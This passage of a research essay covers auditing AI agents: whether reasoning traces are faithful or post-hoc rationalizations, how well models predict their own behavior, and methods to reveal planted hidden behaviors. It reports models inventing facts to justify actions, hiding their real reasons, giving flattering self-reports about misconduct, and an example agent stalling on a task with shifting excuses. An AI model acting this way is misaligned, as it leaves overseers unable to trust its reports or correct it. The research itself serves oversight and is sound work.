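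In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and did so. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, they judged that the model had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call.

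Two problems weaken these results as evidence of rationalization. Both teams kept steering the model while it was writing, so the steering could have changed the reasoning or the final choice directly. A probe can also succeed because the request makes the right choice obvious. If a model immediately detects that no tool can play music and then writes that, it has given its real reason. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that reasoning can still be faithful when it follows a settled conclusion.

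How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe of the model's internal activations with a monitor that read only the text. On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer well before the monitor. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate, which suggests the model was working out its answer as it wrote.

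Okcu and colleagues studied an agent running on gpt-oss-20b that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. In the median decision, the agent's preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through.

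The decision appeared in the text much later. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where in the trace the agent committed to a move. The agent's preference had settled before that point in all but one, by a median of 523 tokens. An auditor reading the trace would therefore have seen hundreds of tokens of apparent deliberation after the preference had stopped changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes that steps after a model commits to an answer seem to have no causal influence on it, while the earlier steps are meaningful.

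The first half of the trace mattered in the grid world too. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a similar grid world, a probe identified the next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterward.

Some decisions form even later. In the repeated dilemma described earlier, the model's probabilities for its own move settled only in the last few sentences. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can choose to abstain from acting, found that a probe did no better than a text-only predictor through the first three quarters of the reasoning. The probe's AUC then jumped from 0.68 to 0.976 at the end. According to the paper, a probe at that point may be detecting a decision that the text has already stated.

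### When the text does steer the action

Okcu and colleagues also found strong evidence that reasoning can change an action. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different move. Across 396 of these mismatched pairs, the model gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. It gave the move the agent had originally made in response to the prompt 13% to 17%.

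When the researchers added one sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it every time if the probability of its eventual move had been below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. So even when a preference had stopped changing, different text later in the trace might have overturned it.

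Mouseli and Moayedi found that the file-moving agents described earlier also followed reasoning written for a different history. In a harder version, the agent had to work out that an announced event had reversed a file's lock. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs when it used its own reasoning, and in 39 when it was given reasoning written for the version where the file was unlocked.

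In the simpler version, editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair, while swapping the whole trace changed it in many. The agents seemed to follow the trace's conclusion and plan more than the facts it cited, so an auditor should probably also give the plan more weight than those facts.

Transplanted text shows what reasoning can do, but not how much an agent's own reasoning usually matters. Researchers can measure this by comparing the actions an agent chooses with and without reasoning. In Mouseli and Moayedi's main runs, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the lock rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning, it did so in about 2%. On a separate set of saved prompts, its own reasoning cut the rate from 49% to 6%, while a string of dots of the same length left it at 47%, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length.

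Liu, Wang and colleagues made the same comparison in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) while training agents on household tasks, science experiments and function calls. Actions chosen with reasoning were better throughout training, but actions chosen without it improved just as fast, and the two matched more and more often. When they inserted reasoning that supported a different action, later versions of the agents were more likely to ignore it. An auditor therefore can't assume that reasoning influences a newer version of an agent as strongly as it did the old one.

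Taking the same action with and without reasoning is poor evidence that an agent is rationalizing, because it can reach the right action quickly and then explain it correctly. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when those beliefs were weak.

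Reasoning can also change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it to reach that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis in a task about spotting anachronisms, the models rarely changed their answers. When the researchers inserted a mistaken argument instead, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Finally, an agent's reasoning may steer an action that the agent later explains differently. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists that almost always include a particular item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out. For Einstein, the sentence gave either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific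 groups had co-opted his name). Across 50 such requests, the expected item appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason.

When asked why they had left the item out, the models disclosed the absurd reason in 1% to 18% of cases and the plausible one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they typically made up a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The disclosure rates may be a little low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list. But these results are a good reason to trust a reasoning trace over a later justification when the two disagree.

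### How a rationalization can still predict

A rationalization usually fits the action it accompanies, because the model wrote it to support that action. It can also help predict the next action by reflecting a stable rule, summarizing the situation, or staying in the agent's context and influencing what the agent does next.

An auditor can often predict an agent's decisions from a false stated reason if that reason usually coincides with the real rule. Suppose a customer-service agent approves refunds whenever a complaint is long, but writes that the customer documented the damage well. If length and good documentation go together in 90 of 100 cases, an auditor who believes the stated reason will predict those 90 decisions correctly and get the other ten wrong, for instance when a customer sends one line and a clear photo.

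Some rationalizations reflect the real rule less well. Gemini's geographical argument would have made an auditor's forecast worse, because it pointed away from the model's tendency to answer no.

A rationalization can also help by summarizing the situation. An agent that writes "the customer is angry and the deadline is today" has identified two facts that may affect its next action, even if neither caused its last one. Okcu and colleagues found some support for this by asking their grid-world agent factual questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. They used the answers to forecast whether the agent's preference would switch from a good move to a bad one within the next three sentences. Adding the answers to a behavioral baseline raised the forecast's score from 0.273 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect.

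The answers rarely explained the agent's changes of mind. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the accuracy of any answer changed only 14 times. So an agent's statements can help predict a change without explaining it. However, these statements were replies to direct questions, and the forecast covered only the rest of the same decision. An outsider could often write an equally good summary, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did, so the neutral-summary control described earlier is worth running here.

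Finally, a false reason can become a real one. The agent described earlier defects because of long histories but blames the other player. If its complaint stays in the prompt, the agent may defect in the next round because of it. An auditor who has read the complaint would then be better able to predict that defection, even though the complaint was wrong about the first one.

Studies of agents' old reasoning suggest that this could happen. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, deleted all the reasoning after a chosen turn and had the agent choose its later actions again. The remaining reasoning was sometimes enough for only the next action and sometimes for several more. They then trained agents to reason only when necessary, which cut reasoning by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks while overall performance stayed similar. These agents often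 act without new reasoning. They can read their past actions and observations as well as their old reasoning, so the old reasoning may only partly explain what they do next.

Mouseli and Moayedi kept the actions and observations fixed and varied only whether the agent's earlier replies stayed in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, keeping its old reasoning reduced rule violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions. When it could reason again, it rarely broke the rules either way. In episodes twice as long, keeping the old reasoning cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7% of attempts even when the agent reasoned at every step.

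Outdated notes could also cause mistakes. In the test described earlier, an event locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Keeping the notes roughly tripled Qwen3-8B's wrong moves when the model didn't reason again. Neither study tested whether an agent also acts on reasons that were false from the start.

### Testing whether old reasons shape new actions

An auditor who can restart the agent can test this by removing old rationales from the agent's context while still showing them to the predictor:

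1. Save the agent's state at many points, spread over many episodes.
2. Restart the agent several times from each point with its old rationales in the prompt, and several times with them deleted. Keep the past actions and observations in both versions.
3. For each version, forecast the next action once from behavior alone and once with the old rationales added. Use predictors trained on that version.
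4. Compare the simulatability gains.

An invented result might look like this:

| Old rationales in the agent's prompt | Accuracy from behavior alone | Accuracy with rationales | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Deleted | 72% | 75% | 3 points |

The predictor reads the same rationales in both rows. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, about 7 of the 10 points depend on the agent being able to reread its reasons. The other 3 must come from something else, such as a stable rule or a good summary of the situation.

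Deleting the rationales may also make the agent more erratic, which would lower the gain for a different reason. The auditor can use the repeated restarts to estimate how predictable the agent is in each version and adjust for any difference. Running a version in which the agent sees rationales of similar length from another episode also helps, in case the amount of text matters more than its content. The auditor should score only the first action after each restart, because the histories differ from then on. The auditor must also delete any copies of the rationales in messages or files.

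Logs from Payne and Alloui-Cros's prisoner's dilemma experiments already provide half of this test, because the agents never saw their old rationales. If those rationales improve forecasts of the agents' next moves, it can't be because the agents reread them.

### Warning signs in a log

One sign of rationalization is that the reasons keep changing while the action stays the same. Suppose an agent is told to delete old backups. It leaves them alone, saying first that the disk is busy, then that the permissions are unclear, then that a quieter hour would be safer. Each reason is plausible, but whenever one no longer applies, the agent gives another.

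An action can have several good reasons, so a change in the stated reason is only weak evidence of rationalization. The evidence is much stronger if the agent still doesn't act after the obstacle it cited is gone. The auditor should then predict continued inaction, whatever the agent's latest reason implies.

Rationalization can also show up as nearly identical reasons for opposite actions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models or model settings factual questions along with documents containing a wrong answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki both times, but only once said that he might be a politician. On a measure of similarity in meaning, pairs of reasoning that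 led to opposite answers scored 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 scored by pairs that led to the same answer.

Jeripity Venkata goes too far in concluding that the argument is the wrong thing to read and that stated confidence is more informative. Two texts about the same person will score as similar even if they disagree on one crucial point. The instructions also differed. One version told the model to rely on its own knowledge, and the analysis removed phrases such as "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those phrases may have contained the real reason for the different answers.

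An auditor who finds such a pair in a log should look for a difference between the two situations that the reasons don't mention. If the same difference turns up in many pairs, it may be the real cause, and the auditor can add it to the behavior-only baseline. If none turns up, the choice may be partly random, and how often the agent made each choice in the past predicts its next action better than its reasons do.

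Some stated reasons fit any action. "I weighed the risks and chose the most sensible option" could accompany either cooperation or defection. An auditor can check for this by deleting the sentence that states the decision and seeing whether a predictor can tell which action the rest of the explanation supports.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that an auditor could adapt. It is the percentage by which reading the reasoning reduces a predictor's log loss on the answer. A rationale that raises the predicted probability of the agent's actual move from 50% to 55% reduces the loss by only 14%, while one that raises it from 50% to 95% reduces the loss by 93%.

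A high score doesn't show that the reasons are true. Peng and colleagues designed the measure for reasoning that a model writes when it already knows the answer. In that setting, a very high score suggests that the text is only passing the answer along. When the model was told to hide the answer, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but its choice of each next word depended on the answer even more. A score near zero is easier to interpret. It means that the rationale contains almost no information about the action it accompanies, so the auditor can leave it out of the forecast unless it includes a plan for later.

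## Asking agents to predict themselves, and training them to do it

An auditor who can question the agent can ask it to predict its own actions instead of relying on what it has already written. Before round 4 of the prisoner's dilemma, the auditor could ask "What will you do next?" or "How often do you defect against a player who always cooperates?" The auditor can score the answer like any other forecast.

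Anyone who has read the log might predict the agent's next action, so a correct answer from the agent doesn't show that asking it was useful. To show privileged access, the agent has to predict its own behavior better than an observer with the same information. Nisbett and Wilson set this standard for people.

### Models that learn to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this standard into an experiment. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict one property of its response, such as the second character, whether the response would be an even number, or whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately to see how the model responded.

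Models that had not been trained to predict their own behavior did about as well at it as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Training them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior improved their accuracy. GPT-4o's average rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it had not trained on, although the properties it had to predict were the same as in training.

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict its own behavior, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behavior from the same number of examples. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. In another experiment, the researchers changed the behavior of a model trained to predict itself, and its predictions remained accurate.

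Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting the requested property of that answer. This seems to work only for short, simple outputs. The models struggled to predict even the third word of a response and did poorly on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. This seriously limits the method's use in auditing, because an agent may write hundreds of words of reasoning before it chooses an action.

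### Whether similarity explains the advantage

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o may come from similarity rather than privileged access. Someone could predict an identical twin's answers better than a stranger could, without seeing into the twin's mind, because the two think alike. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could have the same advantage.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting point. The researchers measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

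They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. They got the same result in a second experiment, which tested models on which word should come next in a text.

Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, so their results don't refute those of Binder and colleagues. But they do show that Binder and colleagues' experiment was missing a control. A stronger test would train a close relative of the Llama model on the same examples and see whether it predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

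An observer also needs a fair chance to use the method an agent uses to predict itself. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of a patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

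In one test, four models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after instructions to write a crazy sentence and "low" after instructions to write a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Their judgments were no more accurate than those of other models that saw the same sentence and instructions.

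Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reassessed two other kinds of evidence. The first comes from experiments in which researchers label texts according to a model's internal activity and test whether the model can predict the labels of new texts. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels as well as the model could, using the input alone. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the texts, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the more common label.

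In the second kind, researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects the change. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported internal tampering in these cases too, which suggests they were detecting that something was unusual rather than inspecting their own internal states.

Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, so privileged access isn't enough. A model that predicts its answer by simulating itself would not qualify. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a similar view of the self-prediction studies. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to each model's access to its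 own learned concepts, not to any explicit awareness of how it works.

An auditor can use an accurate forecast whichever explanation is right. But if the agent is only simulating itself, an auditor who can restart it at the same point could instead run it and watch what it does. Asking for a forecast is most useful when the auditor can't recreate the situation, as in a rare emergency or a long interaction with many people.

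### What models say about how they would behave

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can describe their own behavior in situations like these. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to users who are wrong, exploiting a flawed scoring system, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking company policy, handing customers over to a human, and extreme misconduct such as blackmail. They tested six small and mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

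Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the test of giving in to users, for example, the model answers an exam question correctly and the user insists on a different answer. Each exam subject is a separate situation, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned its correct answers in that subject. They then compared 15 ways of predicting these rates. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Predicting the same rate everywhere scores zero. These are the most relevant results:

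| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
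| Other models' predictions about themselves from the items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

The models' plain descriptions of themselves were almost useless for predicting their behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject. The models predicted better when they saw the exact items, but they did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were drawing on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

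Models had no advantage in reading their own records either. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behavior from their records better than the models did themselves. Sonnet may be a better analyst than some of the smaller models, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

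The 0.53 is not a fair comparison for self-knowledge, because it requires running other models through the same tests. It also depends on how alike the models are. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to one model, so other models' results predicted it well (0.83). For breaking company policy, the model-specific share was about 97%, and other models' behavior did not help predict it (−0.09). Self-knowledge would have been most useful there, but the models' predictions of their own behavior scored only 0.01 when they were given a description and 0.11 when they were given the test items.

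Models' self-predictions from the exact items still had a small correlation (0.12) with what they did after the researchers accounted for other models' behavior. Some of this correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

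### A flattering bias

Models consistently gave more flattering estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, their estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the test items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put themselves 7 points higher than other agents when working from a description.

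Self-reports fell furthest below the real rate on the test of misusing tools under pressure, by an average of 42 points. Describing the test more fully could lower the predicted rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would exploit the scoring system 75% of the time, but its estimate fell to zero when the prompt described the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points.

One reason may be that models answer "would you" questions by stating a policy, but answer questions about AI agents by estimating how often something happens. In a follow-up experiment on the smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general.

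Asking a model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, removed most of the understatement but didn't make its answers more accurate. The average error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about itself. The general answers overestimated exploitation of the scoring system by 31 points, while the self-reports underestimated it by only 2. An auditor should not be reassured by "I would never do that," and should compare a model's answers with its measured behavior before deciding how to correct them.

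### Why agentic tasks are harder to predict

A model that sees an exam question and the user's objection has everything it needs to work out its response, but at the start of a customer-service task it still has to guess what the customer will say, what the tools will return and what it will do at each step. Even when the models saw the exact items, their predictions of their own behavior scored only 0.06 to 0.22 on the four agentic evaluations, compared with 0.20 to 0.43 on the other five.

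These results may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction more than a lack of self-knowledge. The data were also limited, since the two customer-service evaluations had only seven test situations each, and some frontier models never misbehaved in some agentic tests, which left no differences to predict.

An agent can more easily predict its next action when the auditor asks in the middle of a run. It has already seen most of what will affect that action, and it has to predict one action instead of a rate. Blandfort and Pawar didn't test mid-run predictions, so their results don't rule out that these could be useful. The auditor should ask a copy of the agent, because the question and answer could otherwise influence what the agent does next.

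### Explaining a choice and forecasting a rate

These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' own explanations helped predictors slightly more than explanations from other models. But the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues had a model explain one choice, and the explanation only had to help predict the model's choice in a very similar case. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how often they would do something across many situations.

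Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the second task is harder because no single computation contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. The model would have to have learned that rate as a fact about itself, which ordinary training does little to encourage. The information behind a single answer, by contrast, is present in the computation that produces it, so a model could learn to report it.

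The advantage in the Mayne study was also very small, and Blandfort and Pawar's test may not have been sensitive enough to detect one of similar size. They found that models' item-based predictions fitted their own behavior slightly better than other models' behavior (0.27 against 0.25), but they don't consider this evidence of self-knowledge.

The similarity objection also applies to the Mayne result. The other explanations came from different model families, so the advantage of a model's own explanations might partly reflect how differently those families weigh the same facts. If an explanation from a closely related model helped predictors just as much, the result would be evidence that similar models reason alike, not that a model has special access to itself.

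### When training changes the behavior

Developers could try to give a model this knowledge by training it on a record of its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They measured how much a model's tendency to agree with a statement depends on whether agreeing means answering "yes" or "no". Training raised the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its behavior from 0.46 to 0.93 on categories it had not been trained on. For Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

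Training an agent to predict its own behavior also changes that behavior. Suppose an agent approves 80% of refund requests and its developers train it to report that figure. If the training makes it stricter and it now approves 60%, the figure it reports is wrong. The developers can measure the new rate and train the agent again, but that may change the rate again. They need to reach a point where the rate the agent reports matches its actual rate.

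This problem is worse for some models than others. Gemma's behavior shifted by an average of only 5 points in one round of training, while Llama's shifted by 27. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama partly described how it behaved before training. But according to the labels in their results table, its predictions matched its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74). Either way, developers can't trust a model's description of its behavior until they measure that behavior again after training.

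Training can also make a model easier to predict without any self-knowledge. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 after training. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical, so only 0.09 of the increase could reflect better self-knowledge. For Gemma, the same subtraction leaves 0.29 of a 0.41 increase. The gains did not carry over consistently to predictions from exact test items.

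### Rewarding explanations that predict behavior

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models directly for explanations that predict what they do. The method has three steps:

1. The model explains how it handles a type of request.
2. In a separate context, it responds to a particular request of that type without seeing the explanation.
3. A simulator or judge scores how well the explanation fits the response, and reinforcement learning rewards higher scores.

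The reward can change the explanations, the behavior or both.

The researchers first tried this with imaginary coins. A model learned to generate flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and to state that chance for 50 of them. The researchers then used Self-CTRL to improve its descriptions of 40 others and kept the last ten for testing. On those ten, the R² between the stated chances and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the true chances for all the other coins gave almost the same result (0.62). This shows that a model can learn to report the probabilities behind its own behavior, at least when the behavior is as simple as flipping a coin.

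The second test covered refusals of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B wrote short rules for what it would and would not do, and a panel of AI judges scored whether its responses followed them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Before training, the rules made these predictions slightly worse, with an NSG (the share of possible improvement achieved) of −9%. Training the explanations raised the NSG to 81%. In a related test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse under its own rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterward.

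These are large gains, but Gemini had no record of the model's earlier responses. With a log of past refusals, it might have inferred many of the same rules.

Training the behavior instead made the model safer but not easier to predict. Attacks seeking harmful content succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, while NSG on the borderline requests was −29%. The model also refused 10% of ordinary requests, up from 1%. Training both together was a compromise, with an attack success rate of 3.5% and an NSG of 66%. Training only the explanations also changed the model's behavior, reducing successful attacks somewhat.

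The method can also reward empty statements. In early versions, models often drifted toward claiming that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may be true by the model's own idea of safety, but an auditor can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. To address this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific rules, added other rewards and used judges with conflicting ethical views. The training data also had to include both refusals and agreements, because if a model always complies, a vague rule fits its behavior as well as a precise one.

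The judges scored the model's rules as more consistent with its behavior even for hate speech and content for vulnerable audiences, two types of request left out of training. But the method can only teach a model to explain behavior that appears during training, so it may miss rare behavior. The researchers did not test it on agents working through several steps.

### Learning from edited prompts

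Another approach trains a model to predict which changes to a prompt would change its behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI investigator looks for surprising responses in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompts until it finds the cause. In one case, a Gemma model kept misreading a simple function whose inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared. Each edit becomes a yes-or-no training question about whether it would change the model's behavior.

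The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on such questions. Both became substantially better at answering them for new cases, including cases from a different source. They also improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had not included hints.

Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. Only the larger model clearly improved at identifying the hints that had influenced it. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker predictors improved but the stronger ones got worse. An auditor with a capable predictor might therefore do better without these explanations.

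The study found no privileged access. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Qwen also matched Llama at predicting Llama's behavior. In earlier work on hints, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access, but a 2026 study by Li and colleagues found it.

If an outside model can learn as much from the same record, an auditor can train that model to predict the agent's actions instead of training the agent to predict itself. The agent's behavior then stays the same, and the auditor doesn't have to worry that the agent will predict better behavior than it actually shows.

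### Getting a model to report hidden behavior

Sometimes an auditor doesn't know what to ask about, because training can give a model a hidden behavior that appears only under narrow conditions, such as replying in French whenever a prompt contains a rare code. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a tool to make a model describe such behavior.

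They first compare the model's internal activity on its training data with its activity on neutral prompts. The difference is a direction in that activity that represents the learned behavior. They then train a small add-on that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behavior in English, because otherwise it might just start replying in French.

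The tool detected all seven hidden behaviors that researchers had planted in versions of Qwen3-14B. An earlier method trains a single add-on using many models with known behaviors, then applies it to new models. It missed some of the seven behaviors entirely, and in those cases it reported a wrong behavior more than 95% of the time. Overall, the new tool made about half as many false reports as the earlier method.

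The add-on leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so an auditor can question a modified copy without affecting the agent. But the auditor needs access to both the weights and the training data, and could often find the behavior by reading the data. French replies to English prompts, for example, are easy to spot. The add-on is more useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples show, and Kutsyk and Zieliński report that it predicted this kind of wider misbehavior.

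A report can also name a behavior without predicting when it will occur. The judge compared each report with a target sentence such as "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English," which leaves out the code that triggers the switch. An auditor given a report that matched only this sentence would know that the agent sometimes replies in French, but not which prompts trigger it.
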